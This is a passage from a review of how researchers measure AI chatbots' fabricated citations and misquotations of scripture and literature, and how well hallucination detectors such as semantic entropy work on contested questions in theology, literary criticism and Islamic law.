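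The models in the table came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and the newest one that Liu and colleagues tested on legal citations, GPT-5.1, is from late 2025. Neither study shows how often late-2026 models invent references, with or without search. Figures for earlier models are mainly of historical interest. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%, and other experiments between 2023 and 2025 found rates from 19.9% to 91.4%.

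The measured rate of fabrication also depends on what counts as invented. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. The failure rate would be 17% if only titles were checked and 85% if every detail had to be right.

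GPT-4.1 did much better on highly cited papers. Niimi found that it reproduced references almost word for word once a paper had about 1,200 citations, presumably because those references appeared so often in its training data. Few biblical commentaries or critical essays are cited nearly that often. A model could therefore do worse in theology or literary study than in computer science, although neither Niimi nor Xu and colleagues tested those fields.

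Asking a second model whether a reference is real can be unreliable. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, with search switched on. The average accuracy was 38%, while random guessing would give about 50%. ERNIE did best, at 56%, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Claude got 27%. Accuracy this far below chance means the models weren't merely guessing and that something about these references misled them.

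GPT-5 got 36% on that test. But with tools for searching court opinions, it caught 84.4% of the errors in Liu and colleagues' legal test, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. The tests cover different subjects and kinds of error, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that an evaluator should have a model look things up step by step and show what it found, rather than rely on its yes-or-no answer.

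### Counting inventions without identifying them

Estimating how many invented references reach published work is harder, because some genuine references never match a database. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They measured how the share without a match changed over time, so they didn't have to judge each reference.

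The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The researchers treated the earlier level as the rate of misprints, database gaps and other ordinary failures, and attributed the later excess to language models. If 1% of an archive's references had no match before 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated rate of fabrication would be 0.4%, although nobody could tell which references were invented.

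By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of medical and biological journal articles. It was 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four archives would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 if the trend continued. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version.

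The method assumes that nothing besides AI fabrication raised the share of unmatched references after 2022. Authors might also have begun to cite more obscure sources. But the share was higher in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports fabrication as the explanation.

The estimate may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with that title. A wrong reference can pass this test if it has been copied from paper to paper. Xu and colleagues found the same incorrect title in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of it.

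Invented references also tended to name well-known people. When the named authors were real, they had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable genuine references. In theology, a chatbot could credit an invented article to a famous Augustine scholar, so a familiar name shouldn't reassure an evaluator.

### When the database is incomplete

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* shows how much a reported hallucination rate can depend on the database used to check citations. The study tested four commercial models on 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked every statute they cited against a database built from court decisions. When the database held about 467,000 citation records, between 15% and 21% of the models' citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later it had grown to 331 million records, and the apparent hallucination rates for the same answers fell to between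 0.1% and 1.1%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best against the small database and Amazon Nova Pro against the large one, but with only 100 questions, none of the differences between models was statistically clear for either database.

An incomplete citation database is most likely to lack provisions that are rarely cited. If it holds a random share *p* of all citation records, the probability that it includes a provision cited in *k* records overall is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 1% of the records, it has a 99.3% chance of including a provision that courts have cited 500 times, but a 4.9% chance of including one cited five times.

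The study compared the flagged citations with a separate register of legislation. All 54 citations that the small database had flagged in a fifth system's answers were real. The large database flagged only four citations across all the models. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. The fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, falls within the code's range but is missing from every edition in the register. Legislators may have repealed it, but the study could not confirm this.

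Xu and colleagues also found many false alarms when they checked published papers. Their program flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references, and 16 research assistants spent a month checking them. More than half (1,301) were genuine, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. The papers were in computer science, which has excellent indexes, so an evaluator in the humanities should expect a larger share of false alarms.

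Which step of the check is difficult depends on the source. Medieval theologians wrote hundreds of commentaries on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of their time, and many survive only in manuscript. Scholars cite these manuscripts by library, shelfmark and leaf, which can't be looked up in an index of printed works. An untranslated commentary may be catalogued under a Latin, Hebrew or Arabic title, in which case a search for a chatbot's English title won't find it. An out-of-print book of criticism usually has a catalogue entry but may have no searchable text, so the evaluator may need a copy to check the quotation.

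Evaluators should therefore record "not found" and "invented" as separate verdicts. To call a reference invented, they need a complete list of what it could refer to. The Housing Code's numbering is one such list, and the 26 chapters of Anselm's *Proslogion* are another. Xu and colleagues checked the full proceedings of a 2021 conference and confirmed that a cited paper wasn't there.

If no such list exists, an evaluator can still estimate a rate by borrowing the idea of a baseline from Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a program fails to find 30% of the references in a reliable 1990 monograph on medieval sermons, and 37% of a chatbot's references on the same subject. If *f* is the invented share, *b* the baseline and *u* the chatbot's unmatched share, then *u* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*b*, which gives

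*f* = (*u* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) = 0.07/0.70 = 10%

This estimate is far below the 37% that a simple count would give. It could still be too low. Chatbots tend to cite famous works, so their genuine references are probably easier to find than the monograph's.

### Quotations from scripture

Scripture is easier to check than scholarship because no new text is being added to it. The Qur'an has 114 chapters, so a program can store all of it, but it has more than one accepted reading. In the opening chapter, the most widespread reading calls God "master" of the Day of Judgement, while another, common in North and West Africa, calls him "king". A program that stores only one reading would mark the other wrong.

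Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025), in *IslamicEval 2025*, ran a competition on detecting false quotations from the Qur'an and hadith. They asked six fairly small models 251 questions in Arabic and told them to cite evidence. Specialists in Islamic studies then marked every quotation in the 1,506 answers as correct or incorrect, and replaced the incorrect ones with the right text where there was one.

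| Model | Correct Qur'an quotations, % | Correct hadith quotations, % |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 84.1 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 82.0 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 65.3 | 38.2 |
| Jais 13B | 41.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 0.5 |

The two Gemma rows compare a model with and without document retrieval. With retrieval, the share of correct verses rose from 65% to 82%. But the model also quoted three times as many verses, 1,634 instead of 548, so the number of wrong ones rose from about 190 to about 294.

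The competing teams had to find the quotations in the answers, judge whether each one was accurate, and correct the wrong ones. The best team at finding quotations had an average F-score of 90.1%, compared with 36.2% for a baseline that found none. The best team at judging accuracy was right 89.8% of the time, while calling every quotation correct would have scored 70.0%. The best team at correction scored 68.2%, less than one point above a baseline that marked every wrong quotation as impossible to correct (67.5%). That baseline was right whenever a false quotation had no genuine original to restore, which was about two thirds of the time. The models had mostly made these quotations up or distorted them past recognition.

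Mubarak and colleagues counted wrong vowel marks as errors. Such marks can change the meaning of a verse. In Qur'an 9:3, for example, one short vowel decides whether God and his messenger both disown the idolaters, or God disowns both the idolaters and his messenger. Fuzzy matching would barely detect the difference.

Hadith was harder than the Qur'an for both models and teams, partly because the collections are much larger and more varied. The specialists checked hadiths against the six collections that Sunni Muslims regard as most authoritative. Those six exclude the main Shia collections and al-Bayhaqi's collection, which contains "Seek knowledge, even as far as China." A chatbot could accurately quote a hadith from one of these excluded collections and still fail the check.

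Letting a checker decline to give a verdict can reduce wrong verdicts. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin compared seven model outputs on the correction task and withheld a verdict when the outputs disagreed too much. The system withheld a verdict in 44% of cases, which would go to a human expert, and reached 94% accuracy on the rest.

An accurate quotation can also be given the wrong reference. On a test in *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge*, the small Arabic model Fanar-1-9B identified the right verse at its first attempt only 15.6% of the time. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), another competition on Arabic answers, warns that an answer about Islam may be right on its main point but wrong about the verse number or the source. The second edition of IslamicEval, described in *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* (2026), therefore has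 systems check the verse, the hadith's text, its chain of narrators and its claimed source separately. It also adds a task on relevance, which comes closer to testing whether a quotation supports the claim.

Evidence about the Bible is more limited. Gateway News' *AI’s Bible misquotes range from 15% to 60%, YouVersion CEO says* reports Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible app YouVersion, as saying that even the best model misquotes popular translations at least 15% of the time, and some as much as 60%. His percentages include misplaced commas as well as changed words, so they can't be read as rates of invented scripture. YouVersion has not launched a chatbot that answers theological questions because of these misquotations. In November 2026, *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* reported his worry that unreliable quotations from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could gradually change how people understand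 the Bible.

An earlier test by Ben Kaiser had more favourable results. According to the summary in Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024), large models such as GPT-4o recalled verses and whole chapters accurately in all six of his scenarios, while small ones often mixed translations or made up text. Six scenarios are too few to contradict Gruenewald's figures. A proper test of the Bible would need specialists to check each quotation that arises in ordinary answers against a named text, as in the test Mubarak and colleagues built for Islam.

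### Quotations from literature

In *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature*, Poibeau (2024) asked ChatGPT for passages in which a novelist refers to Greek mythology. He named the novel but did not supply its text, as most people would. ChatGPT usually produced convincing passages that the novelist had never written, including imitations of Proust, even when Poibeau insisted on exact quotations. It rarely reported finding nothing. Poibeau gives no exact rate, but he describes invention as "more the rule than the exception" in late 2024.

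He also tried NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. In October 2024 it would at first report no relevant passages, but after a few similar requests it began to invent them. By December it invented fewer passages, but it sometimes denied that a novel contained any references to mythology when the novel plainly did. A test that counted only false quotations would show the improvement but not the new error.

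An evaluator also needs the right edition to check quotations. *Albertine disparue*, the sixth part of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, exists in a long version and in a shorter one, published in 1987 from a typescript in which Proust had cut some 250 pages. A program that searched only the short version would reject many genuine sentences.

A model can alter a text even when the user supplies it. When Poibeau gave ChatGPT a passage from Proust and asked it only to label the mythological names, it recognised nearly all of them but sometimes changed the passage. For example, it replaced "Calypso" with "île de Calypso" (the island of Calypso) to match an earlier phrase. An exact comparison with the original passage would catch that change.

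## Do automatic detectors work when several answers are acceptable?

An evaluator with no source to check an answer against can still look for signs of hallucination in the model's behaviour. The best-known method is to ask the same question many times, since guessed answers often vary.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of Canada. If it answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto", it probably doesn't know. If it answers "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa", it probably does. To ignore differences in wording, a second program groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The detector then computes the semantic entropy, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced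 in 2023:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The four wrong Canadian answers give 1.04 nats and the three Ottawa answers give 0. The evaluator chooses a threshold and treats any score above it as a likely hallucination.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten times whether the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* are real. It answers four times that they are, three times that the governess imagines them, and three times that James left the question undecidable. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats, which is close to the maximum for three groups (1.10) and higher than for the Canadian guesses. The detector therefore flags the answers, although critics have defended all three readings.

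Now suppose the chatbot says ten times that the Council of Trent declared a Friday Mass to be worth two on any other day. The council taught no such thing, but all ten answers fall into one group, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 and the detector doesn't flag the invented doctrine.

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so answers giving three invented plots for James's story would also have scored 1.09 if they had split into groups of the same sizes. The score also depends on how the program groups the answers, and essay-length answers are full of qualifications that can split a group. For example, "The ghosts are real, but the governess exaggerates the danger" implies that the ghosts are real, but not the other way round. If two of the four answers in the first group added that qualification, the program would split the group and the entropy would rise to 1.37.

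### Why a model's answers differ

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the question or task itself and remains however much information the model has.

An ambiguous question is one source of aleatoric uncertainty. "What did Augustine teach about how faith begins?" has two answers because he changed his mind, and the user can specify which one they want by naming a period. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes such questions from clear ones with several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The question about James's ghosts is also clear, so asking the user what they meant would not help.

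| Cause | Example | What a model may do | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The title of a lost sermon | Guess differently each time | High |
| Missing knowledge | The teaching on Friday Masses | Repeat one invention | 0 |
| Ambiguous question | Augustine on how faith begins | Always report his later view | 0 |
| Several defended answers | James's ghosts | Give each in turn | High |

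Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the difference mathematically. They write *p*\* for the distribution of right answers and *p* for the distribution of the model's answers:

total uncertainty = *H*(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\*‖*p*)

The first term is the aleatoric part, which is 0 if only one answer is right. The second term is the epistemic part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *p*\* log(*p*\*/*p*), which is 0 when the model's distribution *p* matches the right one, *p*\*.

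The chatbot's answers about the ghosts split 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 among three readings. If those are the correct shares, the epistemic part is 0 and the model has nothing left to learn. If "undecidable" is the only right answer, the epistemic part is −ln 0.3 (about 1.20 nats). The chatbot's ten answers are the same in both cases, so a score computed from them can't distinguish the two. Tomov and colleagues proved that this holds for every distribution of answers and every such score.

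They also proved that when only one answer is right, high entropy guarantees a large epistemic error, because the model can't have given most of its probability to that answer. In the same setting, low entropy makes a large error unlikely if the model is usually accurate. Semantic entropy therefore has a sound basis for trivia questions, but neither result holds once several answers are right.

Doctrinal disputes fit the scheme badly, because a Catholic and a Baptist would each assign all the probability in *p*\* to one answer about the Eucharist, and their answers would differ. An evaluator who instead used the share of a panel of theologians favoring each answer would measure the distance from a soft label rather than from the truth.

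### How much the detectors degrade

The experiments on ambiguity mostly used short factual questions in English. None of them tested theology or literary criticism, so we can only infer whether their results apply to those fields.

Tomov and colleagues tested detectors on two sets of questions with several right answers, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They estimated the right distribution over answers by counting how often Wikipedia mentioned each answer together with the question's main words. For "one essential component of the fire triangle", the estimates were 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. Each detector's score below is the chance that, given two questions, it ranks the one with the larger epistemic error as more uncertain. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover six models.

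| Detector | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear classifier reading internal states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues call the detectors' results under ambiguity near-random, which is fair for MAQA\* but a little harsh for the best scores on AmbigQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, several detectors did worse than chance. Counting how often an answer is mentioned may be reasonable for a question about fire, but for a question about a poem it would measure how famous a reading is.

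*Why Don't You Know?* uses three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several and one too vague to answer. It scores 16 detectors on how well they picked out the bad answers of five models, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. It averaged 0.444 when the vague questions were mixed with the single-answer ones. Asking models to state their own confidence worked well for single answers (0.611), but its score fell to 0.262 when several were right.

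The two kinds of aleatoric uncertainty misled detectors in opposite ways. When a question had several right answers, correct replies looked like errors. If a model spreads its probability evenly over *N* valid answers, each gets 1/*N*, and a probability-based detector assigns an uncertainty of log *N*. When a question was vague, the models almost never asked what the user meant and instead kept to one interpretation, so their answers looked safer than they were. A limited test on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline, so this isn't only a weakness of older models.

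If these effects carry over to interpretation, a detector would flag a chatbot that presents several readings of James and pass one that always gives the same reading. Tuning a chatbot to lower its entropy could then make it understate the differences between traditions.

### Hallucinations that don't vary

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors escape detection because the models' answers are consistent. They sampled ten answers to most questions. In 39% to 99% of the questions on which the models hallucinated, depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into a single meaning group, so the entropy was 0. The share was lowest for AmbigQA, whose questions have several valid answers, and highest for summaries of financial texts with easily confused names.

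Some of the 99% may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose similarity score passed a threshold, but two summaries that differ in one figure can be very similar, as the Wicked Bible's commandment is to the real one. With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.492 on the summaries, about the same as chance, while a version that used degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.750. The answers therefore seem to have differed in ways that were lost in the grouping.

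Pawar and colleagues also measured how confident a model was in each word or part of a word. This helped detect hallucinations in a single meaning group on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, the model appeared more confident in 21% to 56% of these hallucinations than in the typical sound answer. No detector was best on every dataset.

Li, Dai and Li found a narrower version of the problem in Llama 3 8B, which repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in ten runs. In response, they trained models to phrase correct answers in more varied ways. The models then contradicted themselves more, mainly when hallucinating. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, the score for detecting hallucinations on trivia rose from 0.732 to as much as 0.839. Nobody has tested whether this training would also make a model alternate more between legitimate readings, which would cause more false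 alarms.

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that methods like semantic entropy only sort a model's answers into clusters and don't measure whether those answers are true. Detectors also differ in which answers they flag as doubtful. On a set of science questions, Chen and colleagues compared the 10% that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain with the 10% for which the model was least likely to label its own answer true. If each list had 100 questions, only about 15 would appear on both.

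Tomov and colleagues prove that consistency carries information about truth when a question has one right answer, so this criticism goes too far for those questions. It is much stronger for invented doctrines, because a chatbot can keep repeating the teaching on Friday Masses without making it any more likely that the council taught it.

### Confabulation, semantic illusion and expressed uncertainty

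Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by what happens when someone rephrases the question. They call an error a *semantic illusion* if some rephrasing gets the right answer, which shows that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. People make similar mistakes, as when many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. An error is a *confabulation* if every version of the question gets a confident wrong answer. If no version gets the right answer but at least one gets an admission of doubt, they call it *expressed uncertainty* and don't count it as hallucination.

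They used up to 30 paraphrases of each question, with different instructions and randomness settings, and found that about ten paraphrases gave stable labels. They then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using two fairly small models and trivia-style questions. The table shows the share of wrong answers of each type and the average results for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty. The labels in the columns marked "may decline" also account for an instruction that let the model say "I don't know".

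| | Share, must answer | Share, may decline | Missed, must answer | Missed, may decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

When the models were allowed to decline, they expressed uncertainty in place of most confabulations. On average, the detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained. They were best at finding expressed uncertainty, which a reader could often have noticed unaided. Results varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points.

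Confabulations were also much harder to correct. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but at most 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. This is a reason for an evaluator in theology to give a chatbot the decrees of Trent instead of rephrasing the question.

The rephrasing test needs a known correct answer, because the evaluator has to judge whether any phrasing of the question produced it. Suppose a chatbot says that Augustine abandoned his early view of free will, but argues for continuity when the question is rephrased. If the stored answer is continuity, the first reply is a semantic illusion, but if the stored answer is that he changed his mind, the first reply is correct and there is no hallucination to classify. The test would still work for many claims about sources.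 For example, a chatbot that says under every phrasing that the *Proslogion* has 30 chapters is confabulating, regardless of how readers judge Anselm's argument.

### Estimating ambiguity from the question

A detector that could tell which questions are ambiguous could treat varied answers to them differently. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) try to identify such questions without looking at any answers. They ask a model to list ways of clarifying the question, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups. For "When did the series *The Office* end?", the clarifications would include the British and American versions.

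They argue that answers can mislead in both directions. A model with information about only one version of the series may give the same date for both versions, which hides the ambiguity, and a model may give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing. On three benchmarks, their method scored 63.34 at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, against 60.85 for methods that used answers, where 50 is chance. It also produced between 4 and 26 times less text. That reduction is much larger than the gain in accuracy, and 63.34 is still a weak score.

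The method could help with Augustine, since a good list of clarifications would separate his early and later teaching. It can't help with James's ghosts, because "Are the ghosts real?" has one plain meaning, and Nahum and colleagues exclude clear questions with several valid answers from their scope. Their method should give this question an entropy near 0, and an evaluator might then wrongly attribute the varied answers to missing knowledge.

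In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for ambiguity in a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a question. They had a language model rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. When the probe detects a vague question, the system asks the user for details before it answers. This improved accuracy by 9.48% on average. However, the probe was trained to detect missing details, so it may not flag a question about the Eucharist that is fully specified but that churches answer differently.

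A third approach comes closer to interpretive disputes. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, first predict how ambiguous a question is. They then combine two error detectors, one trained on ambiguous questions and one on clear ones, giving more weight to the one that better suits the question. One of their datasets contains questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", for which both "yes" and "no" count as correct.

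This approach raised semantic entropy's score on that dataset from 0.086 to 0.533 with the model Qwen3 14B, on the same scale from random to perfect. The score reached 0.968 when the researchers supplied the true labels for which questions were contested. But both answers to a contested question counted as correct, so the model could not get one wrong, and a detector could do very well just by recognising contested questions and accepting any answer to them. The score doesn't measure whether an answer supported its "yes" with a real chronicle or an invented one. The dataset also had only 234 training questions and 100 test questions, and another version of the method scored −0.545 on it, worse than random.

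### Learning from labelled errors

The probe for vague questions is one of many detectors that read a model's internal states. Most learn from answers that people have marked as sound or hallucinated. In tests by Kim and colleagues, internal states gave the best uncertainty signal for confabulations, which contain no hedging and may be the same each time the model is asked.

It is hard to know what such a detector has learned. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined leading detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes question answering, summarising and turning structured data into prose. In the data-to-prose task, annotators had marked 86% of one model's responses as hallucinated, compared with about half in the other tasks. A rule that flagged every response in that task and nothing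 else scored 0.712, while the best detector scored 0.746. Detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested on a different dataset scored only between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as chance.

A detector could make the same kind of mistake in theology. If most of the marked errors in its training data were about small churches, it could learn to flag statements about them. An evaluator would need to test it on traditions it had not seen in training.

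A mathematical result suggests that detectors still need examples of errors labelled as errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine many possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector receives true statements from one world, one at a time, without knowing which world it is. It must eventually determine whether everything a chatbot can say is true in that world. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is as hard as identifying the world from true statements alone, which earlier theorists had shown to be impossible for most collections of worlds.

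For example, suppose a detector must learn how many chapters a book has from genuine citations alone, and the book could be any length, even endless. The chatbot cites every possible chapter number. After seeing genuine citations of chapters 1 to 26, the detector can't tell whether chapter 27 doesn't exist or just hasn't come up yet. If it decides that the book ends there, the next genuine citation may prove it wrong, and this can happen indefinitely. A single marked error showing that chapter 27 doesn't exist would settle the question.

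Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection always becomes possible eventually if the detector sees both true and false statements, labelled as such. The proof sets no limit on how many labelled statements the detector may need, and it assumes that every label is correct. It also leaves out computing resources and the user's question. A practical detector may do well enough with far less labelled data, especially if it can look things up.

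Karbasi and colleagues concede that some real statements are not clearly accurate or inaccurate, and reason that detection must therefore be harder in practice than in their model. Their positive result doesn't apply to such statements. If a Catholic labels "the bread remains bread" as false and a Lutheran labels it as true, no single set of facts fits both labels. Taking a majority vote would make the labels consistent, but the detector would then learn to flag minority views as hallucinations.

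The two experts could each train a detector. The Catholic's would flag departures from Catholic teaching and the Lutheran's would flag departures from Lutheran teaching, so the evaluator would have to name the tradition behind each verdict. The experts could train both detectors on the same marked errors about nonexistent chapters, altered quotations and the teaching on Friday Masses, because a Catholic and a Lutheran can agree on those.

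## How well do tests in Islamic law catch misattributed rulings?

Islamic law is a good field for testing whether evaluators can name the tradition behind each verdict, because its schools have recorded their disagreements for more than a thousand years. Jurists in all four Sunni schools draw on the Qur'an, hadith, scholarly consensus and analogy, but weigh them differently.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The founders of the four Sunni schools of law all accepted that Muhammad once led such a prayer, for the king of Abyssinia, but they disagreed about whether the law prescribes it for anyone else. Abu Hanifa and Malik, of the Hanafi and Maliki schools, held that it doesn't, because the prayer was a special privilege of the Prophet. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who founded the other two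 schools, held that it does, because nobody should assume a special privilege without evidence. Sunni jurists regard the four schools as equally legitimate, so an evaluator can't mark either ruling wrong in itself.

"The Hanafi school does not prescribe this prayer" is a claim about what one school teaches, so even a Shafi'i who rejects the ruling can check it in a Hanafi manual. But the name of a school isn't always specific enough. Abu Hanifa's students Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani often disagreed with him, and Hanafi books record all three opinions. Another difficulty is that Hanafis use *wajib* for a duty one step below *fard*, the strictest kind, while the other schools generally treat the two as equivalent. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their grading instructions didn't allow for this, so a judge could mistake a difference in terms for a difference in law.

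### How IslamicLegalBench works

IslamicLegalBench tests free-form answers about seven schools of Islamic law: the four Sunni schools above, the Zahiri school, which has few followers today, and two Shia schools. A specialist in Islamic law read 38 books from these schools, written between the eighth century and the present, and wrote 271 questions with answers. Elmahjub and colleagues turned these into 718 test items in 13 tasks. They favoured texts that are hard to find online, because models are less likely to have memorised them, and left out books that deal only with ritual. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a chatbot errs on everyday questions about prayer or fasting.

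Nine models answered in English from memory, without a search tool. Each took the test once with no examples and once with a few sample questions and answers in the prompt. The results below are from the round with examples. OpenAI's o3 model was the LLM judge. The newest of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about models in late 2026.

| Task | Items | GPT-5 correct, % | GPT-5 hallucinated, % | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct, % | Claude Sonnet 4.5 hallucinated, % |
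|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a book's school | 49 | 91.8 | 6.1 | 89.8 | 8.2 |
| Name its author | 48 | 83.3 | 14.6 | 89.6 | 10.4 |
| Give its century | 49 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 87.8 | 10.2 |
| Say whether it covers a topic | 267 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 90.6 | 8.6 |
| Report which other jurists it cites, and their views | 83 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 24.1 |
| Recall an article of a legal code | 13 | 61.5 | 7.7 | 53.8 | 15.4 |
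| List the conditions of a legal act | 34 | 47.1 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Distinguish two similar rules | 21 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 23.8 |
| Summarise how a written rule applies | 57 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 26.3 |
| Explain the reason for a ruling | 63 | 77.8 | 15.9 | 74.6 | 12.7 |
| Apply a principle to a new case | 12 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 16.7 |
| Compare positions across schools | 5 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
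| Connect a ruling to a legal maxim | 17 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 76.5 | 5.9 |

The task about other jurists comes closest to testing for misattributed rulings, and both models did badly on it. GPT-5 got 39 of the 83 items right, declined one and hallucinated on 34. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 29 right, but declined 22 and hallucinated on 20. At least 22 of GPT-5's 34 hallucinated answers were partly correct. This fits Elmahjub and colleagues' observation that models often correctly report that jurists disagreed but credit the views to the wrong people. A reader who knows about the disagreement could easily find such an answer convincing.

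Both models were better at explaining why a ruling exists than at listing its conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, correctly explained why Hanafi law generally forbids the sale of one debt for another, but made errors when listing the same book's conditions for a sale. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that a model can explain a ruling from general principles but needs exact knowledge of the text to list its conditions. Lists may also be harder because a model that misses one item can't get full marks.

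The high scores on whether a book covers a topic are weak evidence that a model knows the book. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 97.8% on that task but correctly named a book's author only 20.8% of the time. Elmahjub and colleagues built the items from passages that the specialist had found in the books, so "yes" may nearly always be the right answer. If so, a model that said "yes" to everything would score very well, as happened when Dahl and colleagues asked whether court cases existed.

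### Two rates for the best model

GPT-5 gave the most correct answers and had a hallucination rate of 21.25%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 19.18%. The paper gives both figures as the best model's rate.

| Model | Correct, % | Hallucinated, % | False premises accepted, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65 | 21.25 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63 | 19.18 | 4 |
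| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79 | 27.53 | 4 |
| Grok-4 | 61.69 | 27.61 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21 | 33.75 | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.87 | 38.10 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.78 | 31.72 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72 | 59.21 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96 | 57.44 | 37 |

Both hallucination rates are plain averages of 13 task percentages rather than shares of all answers, so the task with five items counts as much as the one with 267. If every item counted equally, GPT-5 would have been correct on 77.0% of items and hallucinated on 17.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been correct on 74.1% and hallucinated on 15.0%. But these figures depend heavily on one kind of question, because more than a third of the items ask only whether a book covers a topic.

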